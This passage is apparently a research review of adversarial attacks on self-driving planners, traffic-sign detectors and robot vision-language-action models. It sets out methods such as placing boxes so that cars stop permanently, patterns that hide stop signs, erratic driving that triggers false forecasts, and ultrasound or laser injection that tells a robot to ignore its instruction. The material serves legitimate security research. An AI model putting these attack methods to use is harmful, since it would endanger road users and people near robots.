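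Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested commercial systems against published attacks. Some attacks succeeded 100 per cent of the time against one function of one product but did not work reliably against other functions and products. Overall success rates were much lower than the earlier papers had suggested. The attacks targeted what the camera records, and the tests did not involve LiDAR.

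Differences between the neural networks probably explain part of the gap, because an attack designed on one model often fails on another. The researchers identified spatial memorisation as another likely cause. When a commercial system recognises a sign, it stores the sign and its location and keeps reporting it until the car has passed that point. If the system reads the sign correctly even once from far away, it can therefore keep reporting the sign despite a sticker that works perfectly close up.

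Earlier papers usually reported the share of frames in which an attack worked. Wang, Xie and colleagues replaced this with measures that take the memory into account. In simplified form, an attack that hides a sign now has to work in every frame of the approach, like the patch that had to keep the van hidden. For a fake sign, the attacker needs only one false reading. If each of n frames independently produces one with probability a, the chance of at least one is

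1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

Over 20 frames, an attack that hides a real sign in 90 per cent of frames succeeds on 12 per cent of approaches (0.9^20), because it must hide the sign in every frame. An attack that makes a fake sign appear in 10 per cent of frames succeeds on 88 per cent of approaches, because the sign needs to appear only once. These figures assume that frames are independent, which real frames are not, and a system that waits for several matching readings before it accepts a sign would be harder to fool with a fake one. But the car's memory of detected signs still makes hiding a sign harder and inventing one easier, so ranking attacks by their success per frame can give the wrong order for the car as a whole.

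The consequences depend on how the car responds to the sign. A false speed limit on the dashboard may only confuse the driver, while a car that brakes for a fake stop sign could be hit from behind. Storing detected signs for less time would reduce the second risk, but it would also make stickers on real signs more likely to work.

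## Closed-loop tests of driving planners

A car's memory for traffic signs can cancel a detector's error before it affects the driving. A planner can also make a bad decision when the detector has made no error. Closed-loop tests, usually run in a simulator, can reveal both cases.

### Stopping and starting beside a box

Suppose a cardboard box stands at the roadside, and the planner stops the car if the box leaves less than 0.5 metres of clearance. The true clearance is exactly 0.5 metres, and the measurements vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so half of them fall below the limit. With ten measurements a second and independent errors, the planner switches between going and stopping about five times a second, although the box never moves. This is a simple example of planning instability. A more precise sensor would not help, since half of its measurements would still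 fall below the limit.

The usual remedy is to change the decision only after several measurements in a row favour the other one. If the planner requires n of them, the average number of measurements between changes is

2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2

That is 2 measurements (a fifth of a second) for n = 1, 62 (about six seconds) for n = 5, and 2,046 (more than three minutes) for n = 10.

Waiting for several measurements before stopping slows the planner's reaction. If someone pushes the box into the car's path, nearly every measurement indicates that the car should stop, but a planner that waits for the fifth one acts 0.4 seconds later than one that acts on the first. At 50 km/h, the car travels 5.6 metres in that time. Waiting for ten measurements delays the reaction by 0.9 seconds, or 12.5 metres.

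A designer could avoid the delay by making the car stop at the first bad measurement and start again only after five good ones. In this example, the car would then stand still beside the box about 97 per cent of the time (62 of every 64 measurements). Anyone could hold up the car by putting the box in the right place.

### Harmless objects that stop a car

In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues presented PlanFuzz, a tool that searches a planner's code for weaknesses of this kind. They assumed an attacker who can only add ordinary things to the scene, such as boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or another car, and keeps them out of the victim car's way. The attacker wants the victim car to stop permanently, brake sharply, or give up a turn or lane change it needs to make.

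Their main example comes from Apollo 5.0. To decide whether a lane was free, the planner took the space between the objects on either side, subtracted a safety buffer of 0.4 metres for each, and compared the result with the car's width of 2.11 metres. If two boxes stand just outside the edges of a lane 2.7 metres wide, which is narrow but normal in a city, the calculated space is

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

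The planner therefore treats the lane as blocked, even though it is empty and the car would fit with almost 30 centimetres to spare on each side. On a single-lane road, the car stops and never starts again.

To search for such cases automatically, the researchers defined when stopping is wrong by writing a set of planning invariants. Each invariant names a driving situation, conditions on the surrounding objects, and a decision that the planner must keep to as long as the conditions hold. For example, when the car is following a lane, it must not stop if all static objects and pedestrians are off the road and staying there, and all other vehicles are either behind it or irrelevant to its path. The conditions come from common driving norms. Stopping for an obstacle in the lane, such as a box, breaks no invariant, although people have deliberately blocked robotaxis by simple means.

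Placing objects at random finds violations slowly, because most placements leave the decision unchanged and don't show where to move the objects next. PlanFuzz therefore measures how close the code came to the wrong decision. If the calculated space in the Apollo example is 2.4 metres, it is 0.29 metres above the threshold at which the planner treats the lane as blocked. Moving one box 10 centimetres closer reduces that difference to 0.19 metres. The full measure combines such differences for all the comparisons that influence the decision with the number of code branches remaining between the current run and the stop command. An evolutionary search keeps the placements with the smallest distance, varies and recombines them, moves any object that breaks the conditions to the nearest permitted place, and runs the planner again.

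Wan and colleagues used PlanFuzz to test the planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI. They gave each planner the true position and size of every object, so perception errors could not affect the results. They found nine flaws, seven of them in both versions of Apollo.

| Software | Situation | Harmless object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Static objects outside the lane | Permanent stop |
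| Apollo | Changing lane | Car following behind | Lane change abandoned |
| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle | Another vehicle or object in front of it | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle | Static object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | Pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | Pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
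| Apollo | Stop sign | Bicycle parked off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware.AI | Following a lane | Static objects outside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware.AI | Following a lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

PlanFuzz's search took 46 seconds per flaw on average, compared with 208 seconds without the distance measure and 165 seconds without the step that enforces the conditions. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the flaws in 24 hours. The researchers started these runs from scenes in which PlanFuzz had already found a flaw, so a developer's full search would take longer.

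They then tested three of the flaws in a simulator with the complete driving stack, running each test more than ten times. With two boxes well outside its lane, the Autoware.AI car stopped about 10 metres short of them and stayed there for at least half an hour. At a junction with four stop signs, Apollo waited for two parked bicycles as if they had arrived first and were about to cross. Apollo treated any bicycle within 5 metres of the centre of a lane as waiting in that lane, and a second bicycle defeated its timeouts.

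In the third case, a car followed close behind. Before changing lane, Apollo checked for vehicles within 2.5 metres of the centre of the target lane. If the lanes are 3.55 metres wide, a car 2.11 metres wide in the middle of the neighbouring lane has its near side 2.495 metres from that centre (3.55 − 1.055). Apollo therefore treated a follower driving normally in its own lane as an obstacle in the target lane. An attacker who followed the car on each new route could keep it from ever reaching its destination.

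The simulator gave these planners cleaner data than a real sensor would. As a check, Wan and colleagues marked out a lane 3.5 metres wide in a car park, put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and manually drove a LiDAR-equipped car through it. They then ran Autoware.AI on the recorded data, and the software detected both objects and decided to stop in every frame. Real LiDAR data can therefore trigger the flaw, although the software wasn't driving the car.

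### Why caution helps the attacker

Only one of the nine flaws looks like a programming mistake, the one in which an object off the road prevents Apollo from passing a stopped vehicle. The other eight come from margins or rules that are too cautious. Designers have good reason to favor caution, because a collision is far worse than a delay, so planners normally stop when the situation is unclear. An attacker can therefore block a road just by making the situation unclear, but to cause a crash must defeat that caution, for example by hiding an object completely.

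Reducing the buffer is harder than it sounds. If a lane has width w, the car has width c and the buffer is b, then objects outside the lane can block it whenever

b > (w − c) / 2

For Apollo's car on a 2.7-metre lane, the limit is 0.295 metres, so a buffer just below that would remove the flaw. But the buffer also covers errors in measuring the box's position. If these errors have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a 40-centimetre buffer would fail to cover them about 3 times in 100,000, and a 29.5-centimetre buffer about 160 times in 100,000, or about fifty times as often.

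Autoware.AI's 1.2-metre buffer is more clearly excessive, because boxes beside the road can block lanes up to 4.35 metres wide. Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that shrinks as the car slows, which might let it creep past the boxes, but they left the design for later work. They could test only open-source planners, so their results can't be used to estimate how many commercial vehicles have similar flaws.

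### Driving that causes a false forecast

An attacker can also create doubt by driving in a way that makes the victim's prediction module forecast a manoeuvre the attacker never makes. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) shifted the positions in recorded car paths by up to a metre, within limits on speed and acceleration. They used an optimiser to search for the shifts that most distorted the forecast of where the car would go next.

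Across three prediction models and three sets of recordings, attacks raised the average distance between forecast and actual positions by 167 per cent. In 62.2 per cent of attacks, the average deviation exceeded 1.85 metres, half the width of a lane. These figures are for a single forecast, but a car makes new ones several times a second. On one set of urban recordings, the increase fell from 239 per cent for a single forecast to 142 per cent when the attack had to last three seconds, and the share of deviations above 1.85 metres fell from 53.6 to 22 per cent. Zhang, Luo and colleagues allow for this in their error propagation graphs, where an attack on prediction needs an error that lasts from frame to frame.

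The effect on the planner can still be severe. In one example, the attacker drives straight ahead in the next lane, wavering by no more than half a metre for three seconds. The forecast's average deviation towards the self-driving car grows from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, and the predicted path crosses the car's. Apollo's planning rules then require the car to brake at 12 metres per second squared, about 1.2 times gravity and more than ordinary tyres can deliver. When the team reproduced a false lane change against the complete Apollo 6.0 stack in a simulator, the car braked. In another example, wavering hid a real lane change from the prediction module for 2.5 seconds, which could be worse because the car would brake too late.

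These examples show what can happen, but the researchers don't report how often hard braking occurs across many scenes. Black-box attacks worked about as well as white-box ones. However, the attacker has to follow the calculated path precisely, probably with software steering the car.

In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) questioned whether a real car could drive such paths. When they reproduced the method, 9 to 14 per cent of its paths needed sharper turns than a car can make. Limiting sideways acceleration doesn't prevent this at low speed. At 2 metres per second, a sideways acceleration of 1 metre per second squared gives a turning radius (v²/a) of 4 metres, which is tighter than most cars can manage.

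With corrected limits, the original attack had almost no effect. For one model, AgentFormer with a map, the average error was 1.83 metres without an attack, 2.34 metres with the original limits and 1.88 metres with the corrected ones. Cao, Xiao and colleagues also designed a stronger attack that optimises the car's acceleration and steering to keep every path drivable. It raised the error to 3.39 metres. Plausible driving can therefore cause large errors in these models, although part of the earlier result depended on impossible turns.

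They then connected the attacked forecasts to two planners. One followed fixed rules, and the other used model predictive control (MPC), repeatedly optimising its path over a short horizon. Each planner either followed a single six-second plan to the end or made a new plan every half second.

| Outcome in 150 scenes | Rule-based planner | MPC planner |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with a single plan | 26 | 10 |
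| Collisions with replanning | 12 | 7 |
| Left the road with a single plan | none | 43 |
| Left the road with replanning | none | 23 |

Replanning more than halved the rule-based planner's collisions, probably because the car could correct a bad decision before it caused a crash. The planner's designers made it keep to the middle of the lane, so it never left the road but also could not dodge an oncoming car.

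The counts with replanning still overstate the danger in some respects. The attacker knew the model and everyone's future movements. The other cars followed their recorded paths regardless, so a car behind did not brake when the self-driving car stopped. One collision the researchers illustrate is a rear-end crash of this kind, which a human driver might have avoided. The researchers also did not compare the counts with results from the same scenes without an attack.

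Training can reduce the effect. Zhang, Hu and colleagues smoothed the paths and added random disturbances to the training data, which cut the error under attack by 26 per cent but raised the normal error by 11 per cent. In the lane-change example, the required braking fell from 12 to 6 metres per second squared. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, trained a model on attacked paths and reported forecasts 46 per cent better under attack and only 3 per cent worse otherwise. With a planner attached, their model also led to significantly fewer collisions and departures from the road.

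### Hidden stop signs and missed stops

Many attacks on detectors look much weaker when tested with the rest of the driving system. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured this difference for printed patterns that hide a stop sign from a camera. They filmed printed signs from 45 down to 4 metres away and recorded how often each detector missed them. They then simulated a car with a tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and standard controllers, and randomly deleted stop-sign detections at the measured miss rates.

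The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h), with ten runs at each speed. The table includes only the speeds at which the car reliably stopped for an ordinary sign. RP₂, FTE and SIB are published attacks. The last column gives the results after Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned two of them.

| Attack and detector | Sign missed, all distances | Ran the sign, original | Ran the sign, redesigned |
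|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% | 100% at 40 km/h |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% | 40% at 40 km/h, 100% at 48 km/h |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% | 10% at 40 km/h, 80% at 48 km/h, 100% at 56 km/h |
| SIB, YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% | not tested |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | not tested |

The original attacks mostly worked at distances too great to affect whether the car stopped in time. The FTE attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign in at least 96 per cent of frames beyond 30 metres, but in almost none between 5 and 20 metres. At 56 km/h the car needs about 20 metres to stop, so it still detected the sign in time. The 71.2 per cent figure for YOLO v2 is even weaker evidence of a successful attack, because that detector missed an ordinary sign 66 per cent of the time, averaged over the same distances, and never recognised one beyond 20 metres.

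Tracking accounts for much of the rest. With Apollo's settings, the tracker drops an object only after six missed frames in a row. Under the SIB attack, YOLO v3 detected the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, just before a car travelling at 48 km/h had to brake. If misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses the sign in six consecutive frames is 0.096⁶, less than one in a million. If the attack hid the sign in 98 per cent of frames, the chance would be 0.98⁶, or 89 per cent.

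An attacker can use the same reasoning. SysAdv, a redesign proposed by Wang, Luo and colleagues, optimises the pattern only for the stretch of road between the point where the detector first recognises the sign and the point where the car must start braking. Within that range, it gives more weight to small images of the sign because they fill more of the camera's frames. The sign's apparent size s is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames showing it at a given size is proportional to 1/s². For example, the sign doubles in apparent size as the car drives the 20 metres from 40 to 20 metres away, then doubles again in only 10 metres. SysAdv made the car run the sign in about 70 per cent of trials on average. The attacker needs a fair idea of the car's braking distance and detector, but not its exact tracker settings.

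The original result of zero per cent also depends on how hard the car is assumed to brake. When the researchers assumed braking at 3.4 instead of 6 metres per second squared, the unmodified FTE attack made the car run the sign in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with Autoware.AI's. At that gentler rate, the car needs 36 metres to stop from 56 km/h, so it should begin braking where the attack works best. The test also deletes detections at random, which spreads the misses out, whereas glare or an awkward angle in a real approach could make them cluster, and the tracker would lose the sign more often.

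The same paper's pedestrian tests provide a counterexample. An existing pattern printed on a T-shirt led to collisions in about 47 per cent of runs, and a redesigned version raised this to 82 per cent. At 56 km/h, the original pattern caused collisions in 60 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the detector. The comparison includes no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so the detectors' own weakness may explain some of these collisions. Even so, the objection holds only for particular attacks, speeds and cars, and a low success rate in the full system may mean that the attacker optimised for the wrong distances.

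### Driving models without separate modules

An end-to-end model has no hand-written buffer for an attacker to measure, but it may also lack the separate tracker that kept the stop signs from being missed. In theory, removing the boundaries between modules could make driving either more or less robust.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. They disturbed only the camera images. The first attack blurred the images, as sound can do by shaking a camera's stabiliser. The second added coloured strips like those that electromagnetic interference can cause, and the third made small digital changes meant to create ghost objects. The attacker had no access to the models and could not query them.

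In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99 per cent. This score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 42. A fall of 99 per cent could mean nine collisions with vehicles (0.6⁹ is about 0.01) or a car that stops after 1 per cent of the route. The score alone is a poor measure of harm because the collisions endanger people, while the stopped car is mainly an obstruction.

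Sahu and colleagues disturbed every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, and report that intermittent disturbance was enough to cause catastrophic failures. A conventional tracker would normally bridge gaps that short. However, all the runs used a single 1,130-metre route in heavy traffic, and the 99 per cent figure is the most extreme result.

Other traffic can make these models drive worse even when the sensor data are correct. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, on more than 500 scenes based on real driving, in which other vehicles cut in, braked suddenly or merged aggressively. Both models drove notably worse than in steady traffic. Some of these manoeuvres would also trouble a human driver, so the decline may not reflect a fault specific to end-to-end models.

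The studies don't show whether end-to-end models withstand attacks better than modular ones, because they compare end-to-end models only with their own normal driving. Sahu and colleagues argue that when perception and planning are joined, a small change in an image can have a disproportionate effect on the driving, and engineers can't easily trace how. Defences that check a detector's boxes for consistency also don't work on a model that outputs no boxes. The detector that Sahu and colleagues built instead compares the overlapping views of three cameras over two successive frames. They trained it to recognise the same three attacks used in their tests, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

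Tests on recordings can partly substitute for closed-loop tests of these models. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five end-to-end models both on recordings and in a closed-loop simulator. AD-MLP's planned paths were the furthest from those of the recorded drivers, and it also drove worst in the simulator. UniAD and VAD did well in both tests. *DriveE2E* still describes closed-loop testing as essential.

### What simulators leave out

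In Sahu and colleagues' tests, the CARLA simulator paused after every twentieth of a second until the model had produced its output. A real car keeps moving while its computer runs, so a planner that works in the simulator could react too late on the road, especially if an attack or a defence adds computation.

The attacks are often as idealised as those in tests on recordings, because researchers edit the camera images in software. Wang, Luo and colleagues instead filmed printed signs on a real road, and they cite earlier work in which results from their simulator closely matched physical tests. But they filmed on sunny days, and their simulated car used only a camera to detect the sign. Rain could make the sign harder to detect or spoil the attacker's pattern, and it would lengthen the braking distance.

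Simulations also leave out the people who might intervene. The simulated Autoware.AI car that stood in front of two boxes for half an hour had no passenger to report the problem and no remote operator to call. A robotaxi company would normally notice sooner, but human help does not always work. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck at traffic cones even though they weren't blocking its way. It called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and the delay lasted more than ten minutes because staff had to come in person.

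## Trials on robot arms: simulation against reality

Attacks are safer to test on robot arms than on cars, because a failed trial usually means a dropped object rather than a crash. Researchers can run an attack thousands of times in a simulator, then repeat it on a real arm to see whether the simulator predicted the outcome. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for four vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement.

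A VLA fuses its sensor data inside one model. An image encoder converts each camera image into lists of numbers. Speech recognition software transcribes the spoken instruction, and a text encoder does the same conversion for the text. A language model processes both together, and a decoder turns the result into a small movement of the arm and gripper. The cycle then repeats with new images, so each run is a closed-loop test.

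OpenVLA, the simplest of the four models, uses one camera. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, adds a wrist camera and the positions of the arm's joints as inputs. The other two, pi0 and pi0-fast, also use several cameras.

### Eight attacks on cameras and microphones

Lu and colleagues chose eight attacks that other researchers had shown to work on individual sensors. All are black-box, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the model.

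| Attack | Effect on what the robot senses |
|---|---|
| Laser blinding | A bright laser saturates the image sensor |
| Light projection | A projector adds a false image to the scene or the lens |
| Laser colour strip | A flickering laser leaves coloured bands, because the camera records each image row by row |
| Electromagnetic colour strip | Interference makes the camera lose rows of the image, which upsets the colours of the rows that follow |
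| Electromagnetic truncation | Interference makes the camera join parts of images that do not belong together |
| Ultrasound blur | Sound disturbs an image stabiliser, which then corrects for movement that never happened |
| Voice denial of service | Inaudible ultrasound drowns out the instruction |
| Voice spoofing | A laser or ultrasound adds words that nobody spoke |

The researchers imitated each camera attack in software at three strengths and applied it to the images in LIBERO, a simulator for robot arms. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each. In Spatial, the same objects appear in different arrangements. In Object, the objects the robot has to move vary between tasks. In Goal, the objects and their layout stay the same and only the instruction changes. Long contains tasks with many steps.

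They then attacked a real Franka arm fitted with a microphone and two cameras, one facing the table and the other on the gripper. They first fine-tuned the models on one hour of recordings in which a person controlled the arm remotely. The task was to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere, and they ran each attack ten times on each model.

### The simulator and the real arm disagree

The first figure in each cell of the table is the task success rate in simulation, averaged over the four suites, with camera attacks at their strongest setting. The second is the number of successes in ten trials on the real arm.

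| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | pi0 | pi0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 5 | 97%, 8 | 94%, 10 | 86%, 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%, 0 | 48%, 0 | 53%, 0 | 61%, 0 |
| Light projection | 39%, 0 | 93%, 1 | 91%, 1 | 84%, 0 |
| Laser colour strip | 6%, 0 | 83%, 0 | 76%, 3 | 78%, 0 |
| Electromagnetic colour strip | 46%, 0 | 96%, 0 | 93%, 6 | 84%, 0 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 2%, 0 | 66%, 0 | 76%, 0 | 76%, 0 |
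| Ultrasound blur | 0%, 0 | 45%, 0 | 61%, 1 | 68%, 0 |
| Voice denial of service | 0%, 0 | 62%, 7 | 18%, 0 | 38%, 3 |
| Voice spoofing | 47%, 3 | 2%, 0 | 78%, 9 | 86%, 9 |

Lu and colleagues describe a "strong alignment" between simulation and reality, which is fair for the voice attacks. The simulator correctly predicted that OpenVLA-OFT would often cope without an instruction but fail when given a false one, and that pi0 would do the opposite.

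For the camera attacks, the claim is only loosely true: they harmed the models both in simulation and on the real arm. Under the strongest camera attacks, the three models with several cameras completed 74 per cent of simulated tasks but only 12 of 180 real trials (7 per cent). The simulator also failed to predict which attacks would do most harm. Light projection hardly affected these models in simulation, but on the real arm it was about as damaging as blinding.

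The starkest case is pi0 under electromagnetic truncation, which kept a 95.2 per cent success rate on the Spatial suite in simulation but fell from 10 out of 10 to 0 out of 10 on the real arm. A result of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31 per cent (0.69¹⁰ is roughly 0.025). But the small sample can't explain the gap, because if the true rate were 95.2 per cent, the chance of ten failures in a row would be less than one in a trillion.

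The different tasks might explain part of the gap between simulation and reality. No LIBERO suite matches the block task, and results vary a lot between suites. Under strong blinding, OpenVLA-OFT kept 87.8 per cent on Spatial but only 5.6 per cent on Object, and the Object result is consistent with its 0 out of 10 on the arm. Training also matters, because a model trained on one task from an hour of recordings may fail on any unfamiliar image, although pi0 and pi0-fast never failed without an attack.

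The simulated attacks may also have been too mild. For laser blinding, the software mixed the original image with a recording of the laser's pattern:

attacked image = (1 − α) × original + α × laser pattern

At the strongest setting, α was 0.9, so a tenth of the original contrast remained. If a cup was 100 brightness levels darker than the table, it was still 10 levels darker after the attack, and a neural network may be able to use that difference. A real laser that saturates the sensor removes the difference completely. Simulated truncation always cut the same band out of the image, but real interference may be less regular.

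The trials cannot separate these explanations. It would help to know how the models performed on the real arm with an ordinary lamp shining into the camera, or with tape over part of the lens. Published traffic sign attacks worked less well on commercial cars than earlier papers had suggested, but in these trials physical attacks did far more harm than their simulated versions. A model that withstands a simulated camera attack may therefore still fail on a real arm.

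### Several cameras and one microphone

In simulation, extra sensors seemed to help a great deal. Under the weakest ultrasound blur, OpenVLA completed 5 per cent of tasks and OpenVLA-OFT 96 per cent. Lu and colleagues credit OpenVLA-OFT's extra camera and joint-position readings. But OpenVLA-OFT also produces its movements differently and had different training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either input.

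In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) put adversarial patches in the images from both cameras of OpenVLA-OFT and pi0 in LIBERO. The average failure rate rose from 3 to 65 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and from 15 to 46 per cent for pi0, while OpenVLA failed every time with a patch in its single view. The two-camera models did better even though neither view was clean, which makes it doubtful that the benefit of a second camera comes from having one clean view.

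Xu and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference. Most recordings used to train OpenVLA show the robot from outside, so an arm appears in nearly every image, and the image encoder may have come to rely too heavily on that shape. The patches that worked against it looked a little like robot arms. pi0's training included wrist-camera images from the start, whereas OpenVLA-OFT's included them only during fine-tuning. This explanation fits the ranking of the three models, but nobody has yet tested it by training the same model with and without wrist images.

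The microphone shows how fusion can work against the robot. In Lu and colleagues' voice spoofing attack, the added words told the robot to ignore its instruction and not move. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a component to make it follow language more closely, succeeded in 7 per cent of Spatial tasks and none in the other three suites. In simplified form, that component adjusts the image features as follows:

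v′ = γ·v + β

Here v stands for the image features, and the model calculates γ and β from the instruction. A false instruction therefore changes how the model processes the whole image, even if the cameras work perfectly. Adding cameras would not help, because the same γ and β could distort the features from all of them.

pi0 and pi0-fast mostly carried on with their tasks. That counts as robustness in the table, but a person who sees a child's hand near the gripper might also tell the robot not to move. A robot that ignores a forged order to stop could ignore a real one too. Checking who gave the order would be safer than training the model to pay less attention to speech.

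### Did the models memorise the scenes?

Lu and colleagues suggest that pi0 and pi0-fast withstood simulated camera attacks because they had memorised which actions go with which scenes and instructions. If so, their simulated scores would be weak evidence of how well the models perceive a damaged image.

The voice denial-of-service results support part of this. When the simulator replaced the instruction with the word "None", OpenVLA-OFT still completed 97.6 per cent of Object tasks and 80.8 per cent of Long tasks, so it must have recognised the task from the scene. In the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene, its success rate fell to 10.2 per cent, about what a model would score by always doing the same one of the ten tasks.

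This does not explain why pi0 was robust to camera attacks. Without an instruction, pi0 completed only about 27 per cent of Spatial and Object tasks, far fewer than OpenVLA-OFT did. It depended more on the instruction and less on familiar scenes, yet under strong blinding it did slightly better than OpenVLA-OFT on average.

A model could also memorise movements. Given the instruction and its joint positions, it might repeat a familiar path with little use of the camera image, which would work as long as the objects were roughly where they had been in training. This could explain how pi0 completed 78 per cent of Object tasks under strong blinding. But pi0 never succeeded under blinding on the real arm, even though training on one block task with an hour of recordings should also encourage memorisation. A direct test would be to move the object, damage the image and see whether the arm reached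 for the object's old position.

### Printed patches

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report the best-documented physical trial of a printed patch. They mounted a patch 18 centimetres square in view of a ROKAE arm, which OpenVLA controlled using one overhead camera.

Earlier patch designs assumed that the attacker had seen the robot's whole run in advance. Here the attacker sees only the first frames, 40 by default, and must choose one fixed patch for the rest of the run. The attack first finds the part of the image the model attends to most and puts the patch there. An optimiser then adjusts the pattern to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to push the arm in a direction that bends its path sharply. This is a grey-box attack because it needs some of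 the model's internal data.

Each task had 50 trials with the patch and 50 without.

| Task on the ROKAE arm | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |

With 50 trials, chance can't account for falls this large. In the bottle task, the 95 per cent range for the true success rate is roughly 58 to 84 per cent without the patch and 5 to 24 per cent with it. The result also agrees with the simulation. With the patch in view, OpenVLA failed about 81 per cent of runs in simulation, and 88 and 92 per cent on the arm.

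The arm trials did not include an ordinary picture of the same size for comparison, so some of the loss may come from having any unfamiliar object in view. Simulations give an idea of how much. Xu and colleagues found that a patch of random noise raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 25 to 47 per cent. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary-looking picture raised it from 23.5 to 39.5 per cent. If an ordinary picture lowered the ROKAE arm's success rate in the bottle task by 20 percentage points, the rate would be about 52 per cent, still far above the 12 per cent recorded under attack.

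The models also responded differently to these controls. Random noise lowered pi0's performance by only about 5 percentage points, and the ordinary picture lowered pi0-fast's by about 6. OpenVLA appears in many of these studies partly because it is openly available, and its sensitivity to harmless objects makes attacks on it look stronger than they might on other models.

Newer models are still vulnerable to patches. Wang, Han and colleagues also tested Hume, a model published in 2026, which failed 82 to 86 per cent of simulated runs, depending on the suite, when the attacker had seen 30 frames. Hume is the most recent model in these studies, none of which tested pi0.5, the 2025 successor to pi0. They tested Hume only in simulation, and its failure rate includes runs that would have failed without a patch.

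### A ball that one, two or three cameras can see

A flat patch has to face the camera. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead printed a pattern on a ball, 3 centimetres in radius, that looks similar from every side. They tested it on Aloha, a robot with two arms and three cameras, one overhead and one on each wrist. The robot ran two models, pi0 and RDT. RDT generates movements by gradually removing noise from a random sequence.

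The attack is black-box. At each step, the optimiser adds a small random change Δ to the pattern P, runs the task, then subtracts the same change and runs it again. If L measures how far the attacker is from the goal, the slope is approximately

[L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ)] / 2c

where c sets the size of the change. Two runs therefore show which way to adjust every pixel at once. The estimate is very noisy, so the process needs many repeats and took about a week.

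The finished ball also worked on the real robot, where RDT's average success rate over five tasks fell from 43.2 to 17.6 per cent and pi0's from 60.2 to 28.4 per cent. Yang and colleagues report a "transfer rate" of 81 to 82 per cent, meaning the fall on the real robot, in percentage points, was about four fifths of the fall in simulation.

That figure understates how closely simulation and reality agree, because the real robot also succeeded less often without the ball. On the same five tasks in simulation, the ball reduced RDT's successes by 54 per cent and pi0's by 51 per cent. On the real robot, the reductions were 59 and 53 per cent, so the ball was at least as harmful relative to unattacked performance. Simulation seems to predict the effect of a printed object better than that of a laser or radio interference, probably because the camera captures the real object as it would any other.

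The paper gives neither the number of real trials nor any results for a plain ball. In simulation, a pattern designed only to make the arm's movement jerky caused a drop of 8 to 12 percentage points, compared with 31 to 40 for the full design. A plain ball would presumably have no more effect than the weaker pattern.

Yang and colleagues also varied how many cameras could see the ball, but only in simulation. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell on an uncluttered tabletop.

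| Cameras that see the ball | RDT | pi0 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 32.3 | 39.9 |
| Two | 26.1 | 31.2 |
| One | 15.8 | 18.6 |
| Overhead camera only | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Wrist cameras only | 17.9 | 21.3 |

Clean views reduce the harm but do not eliminate it, because a VLA mixes features from all three cameras instead of taking a majority vote, in which two clean cameras would overrule the third. Yang and colleagues think the wrist cameras matter more because they show the object the robot is about to grip. There are also two wrist cameras, which may account for some of the difference.

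### Ordinary changes can do as much harm

Robots also fail when nobody is attacking them. *VLATest*, a 2024 study that Lu and colleagues cite, examined how VLAs cope with obstacles, different lighting, moved cameras and objects that were not in their training data. Such failures provide a baseline for judging attacks, because a model that cannot handle a moved lamp is not ready for an open workplace even without an attacker.

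Yang and colleagues' simulations allow a direct comparison. Each task had an easy version with an uncluttered table and a hard version with random lighting, different materials and irrelevant objects. These are the reported average success rates over 13 tasks. They differ from the averages of the individual task results by up to about 2 percentage points, which is too little to affect the comparison.

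| Simulated conditions | RDT | pi0 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 57.1% | 75.1% |
| Easy, with the ball | 25.7% | 36.4% |
| Hard | 33.5% | 35.4% |
| Hard, with the ball | 2.1% | 1.9% |

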